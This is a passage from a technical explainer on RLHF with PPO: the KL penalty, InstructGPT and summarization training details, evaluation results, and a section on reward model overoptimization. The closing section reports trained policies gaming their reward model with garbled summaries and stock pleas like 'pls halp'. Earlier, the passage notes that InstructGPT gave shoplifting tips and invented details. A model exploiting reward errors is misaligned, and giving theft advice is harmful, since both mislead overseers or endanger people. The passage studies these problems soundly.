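Most of the departure from the reference model happened at the first token. Since a token's advantage depends only on rewards from that token onward, the first token's penalty doesn't lower the advantages of the three tokens after it.

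The penalty has to be part of the reward. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that adding the log ratio directly to the loss and differentiating it has no effect on average. Because probabilities sum to 1, the gradients of the log-probabilities average to zero over the policy's own samples. When the log ratio is part of the reward, it multiplies those gradients, and the average is the gradient of the KL divergence.

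The coefficient strongly affects how far the policy moves. Stiennon and colleagues trained three 1.3-billion-parameter policies from the same starting point and with the same reward model. Coefficients of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 led to KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0, so halving the coefficient made the divergence five times as large. Their final 6.7-billion-parameter policy reached a divergence of 14.0 with a coefficient of 0.05, so its average penalty was 0.7 points.

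Even these policies may have been far from the theoretical optimum. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula for the policy that maximizes the penalized reward. The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the response's reward and $\beta$ is the penalty coefficient, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Scoring 0.1 higher than another response would multiply a response's relative probability by 7.4 with a coefficient of 0.05, and by 148 with 0.02. Small errors in the reward model could therefore have large effects on a fully optimized policy.

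Xu and colleagues also tried several coefficients on a dialogue task and scored the results with a separate reward model. The average score was 0.705 with no penalty, 0.720 with a coefficient of 0.05, 0.718 with 0.1 and 0.629 with 0.2, so the strongest penalty did worse than none. A reward model may fail to detect problems that people would notice, so this is weak evidence that developers can do without the penalty.

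### The four networks

| Network | What it computes | Starts from | Does PPO update it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | The response, and the probability of each token | SFT model | Yes |
| Reference model | Its own probability for each of those tokens | SFT model | No |
| Reward model | One score for the complete response | SFT model, then training on comparisons | No |
| Value model | The reward still to come, before each token | Reward model | Yes |

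The value model predicts the final score minus the KL penalties for the remaining tokens. Since it processes the same text as the policy, the two could share most of their weights. Ziegler and colleagues did this in 2019, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the value model in many RLHF systems as a small extra output attached to the policy.

Stiennon and colleagues used a separate network for the value model, because its updates could partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training. In their comparison, separate networks led to clearly higher rewards than a shared one, but needed more memory. A separate value model can also start from the weights of the reward model, which has already learned to predict scores. Huang and colleagues say this can greatly improve the first updates to the policy. They describe the trained value model as a reward model that works on every token.

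Running four networks takes a lot of memory. Even with eight H100 GPUs per machine, Huang and colleagues moved the reference and reward models to CPU memory when they trained their 6.9-billion-parameter policy. These two models are easier to move because PPO doesn't update them, so they need no gradients or optimizer data.

### One iteration of InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues trained each policy on 256,000 responses, in 500 iterations of 512 responses each. They had only about 31,000 different prompts, so the policy answered each one about eight times. An iteration works like this:

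1. **Write.** The policy answers 512 prompts. The program samples at a temperature of 1, meaning that it uses the policy's probabilities without sharpening or flattening them, and it records the probability of each chosen token.
2. **Score.** The reward model scores every complete response. The reference model computes its own probabilities for the same tokens, and the program combines these with the scores to get a reward for each token.
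3. **Estimate the advantages.** The program applies GAE to the value model's predictions, without a discount.
4. **Update.** The program divides the responses at random into 8 minibatches of 64. It takes one gradient step on each, using a clip range of 0.2, and updates the value model as well.

This adds up to 4,000 gradient steps. The policy's learning rate rose from a tenth of its full value over the first ten iterations, then stayed constant. The researchers also kept a moving average of the weights with a decay rate of 0.992, which smooths out the noise from individual updates by averaging over roughly the last 125.

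To make the starting policy for PPO, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the demonstrations for two passes and mixed in 10% pretraining data, because they found that this helped the later PPO training. The resulting model was also the reference for the KL penalty. The SFT model that OpenAI used as a baseline in its evaluations was a different model, which had gone through the demonstrations 16 times.

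### How often clipping acts

The summarization project reused its responses more, making four passes over each batch. The table compares InstructGPT with Huang and colleagues' reproduction of that project.

| | Summarization reproduction | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Responses in total | 1,000,000 | 256,000 |
| Responses per batch | 512 | 512 |
| Minibatches | 1 | 8 |
| Passes through each batch | 4 | 1 |
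| Gradient steps per batch | 4 | 8 |
| Gradient steps in total | About 7,800 | 4,000 |

Clipping never affects the first step on a batch, so in InstructGPT it can have an effect only from the second minibatch onward. Before the eighth minibatch's step, the policy has taken seven steps, and some ratios may have moved outside the range of 0.8 to 1.2. But none of those steps used the responses in the eighth minibatch, so their ratios have changed only because the policy was updated on other responses.

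The summarization setup makes four passes over each batch, so PPO trains on the same responses repeatedly. The first pass tends to raise the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lower that of tokens with negative ones, which moves the ratios toward the limits where clipping removes the gradient. Clipping therefore has more effect in this setup, although each batch gets fewer gradient steps.

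Lambert points out that developers often take only one gradient step per batch when training language models, in which case clipping never takes effect and the KL penalty is the main restraint on the policy. The Tülu 3 project, for instance, made four PPO updates per batch for its 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, but only one for its 405-billion-parameter model, to keep training stable. To see whether clipping matters in a particular run, developers can track the clip fraction, the share of samples whose ratios are outside the clipping range.

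*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) found that clipping affected less than 5% of the loss per batch on average, for every dataset and model tested. A policy based on Llama 7B learned just as well when clipping was removed for both the policy and the value model. On simulated robots, the probability ratios left the clipping range far more often. Ahmadian and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that a robot's policy starts out random, while a fine-tuned language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, so large and erratic updates are less likely.

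This result may not apply to training that reuses each batch more. DAPO, a later method that Lambert describes, takes 16 gradient steps per batch. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that clipping-related instabilities have appeared as training has scaled up. It replaces clipping with a quadratic penalty, which still provides a gradient when a ratio has moved too far.

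*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) calls the reuse of batches "weakly off-policy" because the policy learns from responses generated by a slightly older version of itself. In this analysis, the updates remain meaningful only while the KL divergence from that older version is small. The analysis also treats the value model as a source of error, since its predictions lag behind the changing policy and feed into the next update.

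### Mixing in pretraining: PPO-ptx

In OpenAI's first experiments with InstructGPT, PPO made the model worse at some standard tasks, including answering questions about a passage and translating French into English. The researchers' remedy, PPO-ptx, continues pretraining the policy while PPO trains it. The combined objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[ r(x, y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \Big] + \gamma_{\text{ptx}}\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[ \ln \pi_\theta(x) \big].$$

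The first part is the penalized reward. The second is the usual pretraining objective, which rewards the policy for giving a high probability to text from GPT-3's training data. Its coefficient, $\gamma_{\text{ptx}}$, is unrelated to the discount, although Ouyang and colleagues also call it $\gamma$.

The program draws eight pretraining examples for every response the policy writes, so a minibatch of 64 responses comes with 512 pretraining examples. It computes the PPO gradient and the pretraining gradient one after the other, multiplies the pretraining gradient by 27.8, and adds the two before changing the weights. The value of 27.8 means little on its own because the two objectives use different units, and the researchers found it by trying a range of values. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, any coefficient of at least 20 reversed the declines in performance on two reading tests, SQuAD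 and DROP. Higher values also lowered the reward, but 27.8 worked well for all three model sizes.

Strengthening the KL penalty instead of using the pretraining term didn't fully reverse the model's loss of abilities, even at a coefficient of 2.0, which is 100 times the normal value. It also sharply reduced the reward. This test used the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with the original GPT-3 as the reference model.

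The likely reason is that the KL penalty only measures changes in the policy's responses to customers' prompts. If the same weight updates make the policy worse at translation, and few customers ask for translations, the penalty hardly increases. The pretraining term covers a much wider range of text. Adding it recovered most of the lost ability without making labelers like the responses less. The name InstructGPT usually refers to models trained with this term.

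### Which implementation details matter

Huang and colleagues list more than 20 details they needed to get right to reproduce the summarization project. Several are unrelated to the mathematics of PPO but can stop it from working.

Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the same policy gives the same token a different probability each time. The probability ratios then differ from 1 before PPO has changed any weights, and the KL penalty becomes unreliable. Huang and colleagues therefore turned dropout off in all three stages of training.

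The handling of the end-of-text token also matters. Many programs use it to pad short responses so that every item in a batch has the same length. But supervised fine-tuning ignores padding, so a model trained this way never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues used a separate padding token. They also gave summaries without an end-of-text token a fixed score of −1, which encourages the policy to finish within the limit and avoids relying on the reward model to score incomplete text.

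The scale of the rewards also matters. The original code had an option to divide the rewards in each minibatch by their standard deviation. When Huang and colleagues used it, the policy wrote shorter summaries, and GPT-3.5, their judge, preferred them less often. Among summaries of similar length, the rescaling made little difference to GPT-3.5's preferences.

The code also normalized the advantages by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Xu and colleagues tested advantage normalization, a batch size larger than 64, and slowly updating the reference model with a moving average of the policy's weights. They used Llama 2 7B for dialogue and CodeLlama 34B for programming problems from APPS and CodeContest. For the programming problems, the reward came from running test cases, not from a reward model. Each row in the table adds one change to the row above.

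| | Dialogue score | APPS, easiest | APPS, hardest | CodeContest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| + normalized advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| + large batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

The APPS figures give the share of problems solved within five attempts, and the CodeContest figures the share solved within 1,000.

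On dialogue, basic PPO achieved nearly all of the improvement. On code, basic PPO made the supervised model much worse, but PPO with the changes made it much better. A researcher who tried only basic PPO could easily have concluded that PPO doesn't work for programming.

Xu and colleagues say that large batches helped most, but in these columns normalizing the advantages improved the code results more. The order of the changes may have affected this, since normalization was added first, when there was the most lost performance to recover.

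The InstructGPT paper says the researchers computed the KL penalty from the supervised models that training started from, although the paper has been credited with the moving reference model. It does mention a moving average of the weights, but not as the reference for that penalty.

A moving reference model limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can eventually move from its starting point. Xu and colleagues argue that a fixed reference model can hold the policy too close to that point on difficult tasks. Their argument makes sense for code, where the tests remain accurate however much the policy changes. A learned reward model, however, becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the text the reward model was trained on. On dialogue, the moving reference model raised the score by only 0.002.

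*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) deals with this problem by correcting the reward model for the new policy's responses after each round of training. Each time, it also resets the value model and makes the previous round's policy the new reference model. The paper acknowledges that changing the reference model weakens the KL penalty. Lowering the KL coefficient in ordinary PPO also improved the results, but not as much as the full method.

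### Value models and long responses

Starting the value model from the reward model worked for short summaries but can cause serious problems with longer responses. Yuan and colleagues trained a model to solve competition mathematics problems using long chains of reasoning, and a program checked the final answer. With the usual PPO settings, the responses quickly became much shorter and the model's accuracy fell.

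They traced this to the value model's starting weights. A reward model tends to give unfinished text low scores. In Huang and colleagues' example summary, its output is −4.87 after the first token, 0.24 just before the end-of-text token and 0.65 at the end. If a value model starts out making these predictions, then with $\lambda = 1$ and ignoring the KL penalty, the second token's advantage is 0.65 − (−4.87) = 5.52, while the end-of-text token's is 0.65 − 0.24 = 0.41. PPO would strongly reinforce the early tokens just because the value model's predictions there were too low.

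The usual GAE setting of $\lambda = 0.95$ is also a problem because it shrinks the final reward's direct contribution to a token's advantage by 5% for every token between them. In a 48-token summary, about 9% of the reward reaches the first token. In a 100-token response the figure is 0.6%, and in a 1,000-token response it is practically zero. The advantages of early tokens then depend entirely on the predictions of the value model, which is trained on targets where the final reward's contribution shrinks in the same way.

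Yuan and colleagues made two changes. Before PPO began, they trained the value model on responses from a fixed policy until its predictions were accurate. They also used $\lambda = 1$ for the value model's targets, so every token's target included the full final reward, but kept $\lambda = 0.95$ for the policy's advantages to reduce noise. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for high school students, the score rose from 5.6 with ordinary PPO to 49.0. *VAPO* (2025), a later method for training reasoning models, uses both.

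It is less clear whether the policy should also use $\lambda = 1$. In Ahmadian and colleagues' tests on dialogue, the reward was highest at 1 and fell steadily at 0.95, 0.5 and 0. They argue that fine-tuning a language model produces too little noise to justify accepting bias to reduce it. Xu and colleagues also set $\lambda$ to 1. Yuan and colleagues keep the lower value because they expect it to speed up training, which matters more when each response is long and takes a lot of compute to generate.

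## What did the summarization and InstructGPT experiments find?

Both projects measured success by asking people to choose between two outputs. Stiennon and colleagues compared each model's summary of a Reddit post with the one the post's author had written, so a score of 50% means labelers preferred each equally often. Ouyang and colleagues compared each model's responses to customers' prompts with responses from their 175-billion-parameter SFT model, which they chose as the baseline because its quality was near the middle of the models tested.

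### Reddit summaries

The models had to summarize a post in fewer than 48 tokens. The researchers kept 123,169 posts whose authors had written summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, a narrow range that limits the effect of length on the results. The main baselines were supervised models with up to 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned on those summaries.

Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained with human feedback to those written by the original Reddit posters 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. They preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter feedback policy about 70% of the time.

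A larger supervised model would probably not have closed this gap. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate human-written summaries, and evaluators would prefer a perfect imitation to those summaries only half the time. Half isn't a strict limit, because the researchers had every model pick the most probable token at each step, which may filter out some of the human writers' carelessness. Still, this helps explain why the supervised model with 13 billion parameters lost to the model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on comparisons.

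In one example, a 20-year-old man asks for tips before a date at the beach. The supervised model's summary mentions the beach and includes a question about what to bring and do. The feedback model's summary adds that this is his first date ever, that it is tomorrow, that they will cycle there and that he is nervous. Labelers also rated the feedback models higher than the supervised ones on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, with the largest gain in coverage. They gave the top overall mark of 7 to 45% of the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model's summaries, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the human-written reference summaries.

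That last figure shows how modest the human standard was. Reddit users wrote the human summaries by adding a line to their own posts, so the result doesn't mean the policy wrote better summaries than a careful professional would.

Better coverage also takes more words, and the feedback models had learned to write close to the length limit. To control for length, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted the winner of each comparison from which policies wrote the two summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. With that logarithm set to zero, meaning equal lengths, labelers would still be expected to prefer the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written reference summaries about 65% of the time. Length accounted for about a third of the policy's lead over the supervised model.

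This correction assumes that extra length helps every policy equally, which may not be true. But the researchers also compared summaries of similar length, and in every length range the feedback policy's summaries beat both the supervised model's and the authors' own.

### News articles

Stiennon and colleagues then had the Reddit models summarize news articles without further training. Labelers rated each summary from 1 to 7 instead of comparing summaries, because the summaries differed so much in length.

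| Summaries | Average length in characters | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised on Reddit, 6.7B | 127 | 4.41 |
| Pretrained only, with examples in the prompt, 6.7B | 142 | 4.60 |
| Human feedback on Reddit, 6.7B | 175 | 5.25 |
| Supervised on news, 6.7B | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human-written highlights | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, a Google model fine-tuned on news | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

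Fine-tuning on Reddit summaries left the supervised model slightly worse at summarizing news than a pretrained model that had only been shown examples in its prompt. The model trained on human feedback, which started from that supervised model, did almost as well as one fine-tuned on news summaries. This suggests that human feedback taught it something about good summaries in general, while the supervised model had mostly learned the style of Reddit summaries.

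Length can explain only part of the difference in ratings between the two Reddit models. The researchers estimated that 100 more characters would raise the supervised model's rating by 0.38 points and the feedback model's by 0.87. The feedback model's summaries were 48 characters longer, so length would account for between 0.18 and 0.42 points of the 0.84-point gap.

The researchers also suggest that the feedback model would have scored higher if its summaries had been longer. That is plausible, but the size of the gain is very uncertain. Extending the same straight line to 300 characters gives a rating of 6.3, higher than even the rating for the first three sentences, and the standard deviation of this model's summary lengths was only 30 characters.

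### InstructGPT and GPT-3

Ouyang and colleagues tested their models on prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training. Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT 85 ± 3% of the time. Giving GPT-3 the best few-shot prompt the researchers could find narrowed the gap, but labelers still preferred InstructGPT 71 ± 4% of the time.

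The test prompts may have favored InstructGPT, since customers had written them for earlier versions of that model. The researchers therefore repeated the evaluation on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, which were rarely phrased as instructions. The results hardly changed, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse.

Labelers also found that InstructGPT more often attempted the right task, obeyed explicit limits such as a maximum number of paragraphs, and gave answers suitable for a customer assistant.

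Some of this carried over to tasks that were rare in the training data. InstructGPT wrote a story in French about a time-traveling frog and could usually answer questions about code. When asked for the same story in Swedish, it wrote mostly in English. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the behavior and did not measure how often it occurred.

InstructGPT still made simple mistakes. When someone asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories instead of rejecting the premise. It also did worse when a prompt combined several constraints, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. The researchers suspect that it accepted false premises because few training prompts contained them, and they suggest collecting prompts designed to expose such mistakes.

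### What demonstrations and PPO each added

GPT-3 performed worst. GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt did better, the SFT model did better still, and the models trained with PPO performed best.

At 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model 73.4% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model gives a rough estimate of how much training on demonstrations had already improved on GPT-3. The 85% preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3 is 1.73 in log odds, and the 73.4% preference for it over the SFT model is 1.02. If log odds added exactly, the remaining 0.72 would mean that labelers preferred the SFT model to GPT-3 about 67% of the time.

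The true figure is probably higher, because the same arithmetic gives the wrong answer in a case that can be checked against the paper's data. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN, a public collection of language tasks with written instructions. Labelers preferred the FLAN model to the SFT model 29.8% of the time. By the same arithmetic, they should have preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 87% of the time, but they did so only 78% of the time. Since adding the two steps overstates the total, estimating a step from the total probably understates it. Demonstrations and PPO therefore both mattered, and the demonstrations may have contributed as much as PPO.

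The 73.4% also can't be credited to PPO alone. Labelers had written most of the SFT model's training prompts, while the reward model and PPO used mainly customers' prompts, the same kind the researchers used for testing. Some of the gain may come from training on prompts more like the test prompts. The researchers would have needed an SFT model trained on demonstrations for the reward model and PPO prompts to separate the effects.

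### Public task collections

FLAN and T0, a similar collection, reuse existing datasets, which is cheaper than hiring labelers. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from each and used their reward model to pick the best version.

Labelers rated both models higher than plain GPT-3 and about the same as GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt. The researchers describe them as slightly worse than the SFT model, but the gap is large, since labelers preferred them to the SFT model only 27% and 30% of the time. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to them nearly four times out of five.

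The main reason is probably that public datasets are weighted toward tasks whose answers a program can score, such as classification and question answering. Those two tasks made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%. Training on a million examples of easily scored tasks helped these customers less than training on 13,000 demonstrations that included open-ended ones.

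### Truthfulness

One prompt asked for a shopping list based on a recipe for stuffed zucchini. GPT-3 continued the recipe with baking instructions. The labeler's demonstration listed the nine ingredients. InstructGPT listed them too, but added amounts that weren't in the recipe, such as eight zucchini and a pound of beef.

Ouyang and colleagues call this a closed-domain hallucination because the answer should use only information from the prompt. They report that InstructGPT hallucinated on 21% of closed-domain tasks and GPT-3 on 41%. OpenAI's announcement gives similar figures and adds one for the SFT model.

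| | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-domain hallucinations | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |

All of the reduction in made-up information relative to GPT-3 came from training on the demonstrations. PPO then more than doubled the rate of made-up information, even though labelers preferred its responses. This is probably because labelers put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness when they ranked the training responses, and because the SFT model had learned from many very short demonstrations, which leave little room for making things up. Neither paper tested these explanations.

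The results on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, are harder to interpret. According to the paper's introduction, InstructGPT gave answers that were both true and informative about twice as often as GPT-3. The results section, which uses human ratings, describes the improvements as "small but significant". According to the acknowledgments, two of the test's creators pointed out that its automatic scores overstated the gains of the PPO models. The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

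### Toxicity and bias

To test for toxicity, Ouyang and colleagues gave the models the beginnings of sentences, many of them offensive, to complete. Perspective, an automatic classifier, then scored the completions. The table gives average scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, where higher means more toxic.

| Instruction | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
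| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

When asked to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. This advantage disappeared without the request, and when asked for offensive text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. Human ratings showed the same pattern in the first two cases.

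All three rows make sense if the training taught the model to follow instructions but little about which ones to refuse. Better instruction-following also made the model more useful to people with bad intentions. When someone asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 produced a list of unrelated questions, while InstructGPT gave advice that included switching bar codes and bribing an employee.

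The SFT model was the least toxic in the human evaluation, but raters also found its completions the least plausible and liked them least. Its low toxicity may be partly due to writing very little.

OpenAI also reports no significant difference between GPT-3 and InstructGPT in how often they produced sexual or violent content, denigrated protected groups or encouraged abuse in response to customers' prompts. Both models' rates were low, which leaves little room to detect an improvement.

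To measure bias, the researchers used pairs of sentences that differ only in a detail such as a pronoun. For example, a mechanic tells a customer that "he" or "she" has finished a repair. They calculated the entropy of the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences, which is 1 bit if the probabilities are equal and 0 if one sentence gets all the probability. A split of 80% to 20% gives 0.72 bits.

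The training did not reduce bias as measured by two tests, Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, on which a lower score means more bias. GPT-3 averaged 0.735 bits on Winogender and 0.410 on CrowS-Pairs, while InstructGPT averaged 0.737 and 0.413. When the researchers asked for respectful text, InstructGPT's scores fell to 0.696 and 0.243.

This measure is seriously flawed because it reflects how certain a model is but not whether it favors the stereotype. A model that always chose the unstereotypical sentence would count as completely biased. Ouyang and colleagues saw no clear pattern in the choices and concluded that the instructed models had become more certain in general.

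### The alignment tax

Training on customers' prompts made the models worse at some other tasks. The researchers call this loss an alignment tax. They consider it important because developers may not adopt a safety technique that makes their models less capable.

The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter models without examples in the prompt. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible continuation of a description. In SQuAD and DROP, it answers questions about a passage, and DROP requires some counting or arithmetic. Scores on both measure how well the words of an answer match the expected ones. The translation score, BLEU, measures overlap with a human translation.

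| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| SQuAD | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

PPO alone scored about 21 points lower than GPT-3 on SQuAD and about 15 points lower on translation. PPO-ptx, which continues pretraining alongside PPO, recovered 78% of the loss on SQuAD and 69% of the loss on translation. It scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag but recovered only 15% of the loss on DROP.

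The DROP result changes when the prompt includes worked examples. GPT-3 then scored 35.3, PPO 27.8 and PPO-ptx 33.3, so the pretraining term recovered about three quarters of the loss. The SFT model scored 35.9, slightly above GPT-3, although it had scored nearly 12 points below GPT-3 without examples, so it evidently hadn't lost the ability to do the task. Perhaps it answered in full sentences when it had no examples to copy, and the scoring penalized the extra words. Some of the measured alignment tax may therefore reflect a change in style, though this can't explain why PPO still scored below GPT-3 with examples.

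A stronger KL penalty could not replace the pretraining term, because the penalty measures only changes in the policy's responses to customers' prompts. Too strong a penalty also prevents the policy from improving on those prompts. When the researchers varied the KL coefficient with the pretraining term in place, labelers rated the outputs best at about 0.01 to 0.02 and poorly at 0 and 2. This is better evidence for using some penalty than results scored by another reward model, because people judged the outputs.

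The pretraining term has drawbacks. It doubled the training time. With a smaller share of pretraining data, the model's predictions of ordinary text often got worse during training, while a larger share seemed to improve labelers' ratings but took several times as long. The term may also restore habits that the developers don't want, since the web text contains them. The alignment tax can also return with longer training. When the researchers trained 1.3-billion-parameter models for twice as long, the scores on SQuAD and DROP started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

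### Compute and labor

Ouyang and colleagues measure compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a computer performs in a day at $10^{15}$ operations per second.

| Training the 175-billion-parameter model | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (GPT-3) | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| PPO-ptx | 60 | 1.6% |

The researchers conclude that, for their customers' tasks, aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones. The result for the 1.3-billion-parameter model strongly supports this. Among the alignment methods, however, PPO-ptx took 12 times as much compute as supervised fine-tuning and also needed the labelers' rankings.

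Reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter summarization policy took about 320 GPU-days. Training covered a million summaries of at most 48 tokens each, so each summary took about 28 seconds of GPU time. Stiennon and colleagues list this computing time among the limitations of their work.

### Weaknesses in the evaluations

Most of the judges came from the same pool of labelers whose choices had been used to train the reward models. The researchers had trained InstructGPT to produce outputs these labelers would prefer, and had also used labelers' ratings to pick the final versions of the models. A high score from these judges shows that the optimization worked, but is weaker evidence that other people would like the outputs.

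Ouyang and colleagues partly answered this objection with a second group of labelers who had produced no training data. These labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group. The result rules out the possibility that the model had only memorized the tastes of 40 people, but it doesn't show what the wider public would prefer, because both groups came from the same two companies. None of the judges were the customers who had written the prompts.

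A more basic limitation is that Stiennon and colleagues paid labelers for thousands of hours of comparisons, while their supervised models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written for free. A fair test would have been to pay the same labelers to spend the same time writing excellent summaries, and then fine-tune a model on those. The researchers acknowledge this and say it would have been too expensive. Their result therefore shows that carefully collected comparisons beat ordinary demonstrations, but not that comparisons are the better use of a labeler's time.

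InstructGPT has a smaller version of the same gap, because its labelers did write the demonstrations. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) studies how to divide a fixed annotation budget between supervised fine-tuning and training on preferences. It tests models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and assumes that prompts are already available and that engineering costs are the same for both methods.

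These results are for research models, and customers mostly used models trained differently. OpenAI noted in a footnote to its announcement that the deployed versions used the same feedback data but a "slightly different training method". It later explained that it had trained several of them, including text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, by supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7, so customers' satisfaction with those models is not evidence for PPO. The later text-davinci-003 did use PPO.

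### Replication

The summarization results have held up better than most because OpenAI released its comparisons. Huang and colleagues used them in their reproduction, which started from the openly available Pythia models. They chose summarization partly because instruction-following is much harder to evaluate.

Their policies improved with size, as OpenAI's had. The judge preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the Reddit authors' own nearly 80% of the time, and both larger sizes beat the 1.3-billion-parameter policy that OpenAI had released. PPO beat supervised fine-tuning at every summary length, so the gain didn't come from length alone.

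However, the judge was GPT-3.5. Its preference for the PPO summaries grew with their length, and Huang and colleagues could not tell whether it was biased toward length or the longer summaries were better. The 80% is therefore not comparable with the 70% that OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter policy got from human judges.

The smallest models were also unreliable. Two of the four 1-billion-parameter runs moved far from the reference model, with KL divergences of about 50 and 85. They earned high rewards, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the post authors' own less than 20% of the time. These policies had started leaving out the spaces between words. The reward model for this size was poor from the start, agreeing with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of comparisons, while the larger ones agreed on 73% and 77%.

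Huang and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned models' summaries, token by token, with what the pretrained model would have written next. The pretrained model would usually have chosen the same token. The differences were concentrated at the beginning of the summary and at the end, where the fine-tuned models stopped and the pretrained model kept going. Huang and colleagues infer that most of the ability to summarize came from pretraining, which fits OpenAI's view that human feedback mainly brings out abilities a model already has.

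## What happens when a model is trained too hard against its reward model?

When Huang and colleagues reproduced the summarization project, two of their smallest policies received high rewards for summaries that left out the spaces between words. This is an extreme case of overoptimization, in which training keeps raising the reward model's score after people's preference for the outputs has started to fall. Overoptimization is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

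### How training finds the reward model's errors

A reward model learns from comparisons between responses that earlier models wrote. Its scores are roughly right for similar responses, but it has to extrapolate on unfamiliar text, and some of those scores are much too high. PPO makes high-scoring responses more likely, including those the reward model has overrated. As the policy changes, it also writes more text unlike the reward model's training data, so the reward model makes more mistakes.

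Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, showed that the training comparisons do little to determine how a reward model scores unfamiliar text. They trained 25 reward models of each size on the same data, changing only the random seeds. The models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons of summaries, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. The disagreement between reward models grew as PPO trained a policy against one of them.

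*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) distinguishes several ways in which a proxy can go wrong. The simplest is noise. Suppose that a reward model's score is the true reward plus an independent error, that both are normally distributed, and that the error accounts for a quarter of the variance in the scores. A response that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1.5 points better. The score overstates the improvement, but higher-scoring responses are still better on average, so this kind of noise can't make the true reward fall.

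For answers to get worse as training continues, the reward model must have learned a pattern that doesn't hold outside its training data. If the longer response was always better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is better at any length. The policy can then keep lengthening its answers beyond what people want. Gao and colleagues expect this kind of error to cause most of the decline in quality.

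### Human preference at different KL penalties

To measure the decline, Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an early version of their reward model, using different coefficients for the KL penalty. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones.

With light optimization, labelers preferred the policy's summaries to the supervised model's. With a weaker penalty, the policy moved further from the supervised model, and the reward model predicted that labelers would like its summaries even more, but labelers liked them less. Eventually the predictions were negatively correlated with labelers' choices.

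The researchers published eight summaries from a policy with a KL divergence of about 250, compared with 14 for their final model. One post came from a tenant whose fridge had been broken for a month, and its summary begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" All eight summaries contain the phrase "negatively effecting", and five end with "pls halp".

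These summaries still convey roughly what each post is about, so the reward model still rewarded relevant content. The pleas for help may be an exaggerated form of a known bias, because the policy was trained against a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, and reward models of that size tended to reward a pointless "What should I do?"

### Best-of-N sampling

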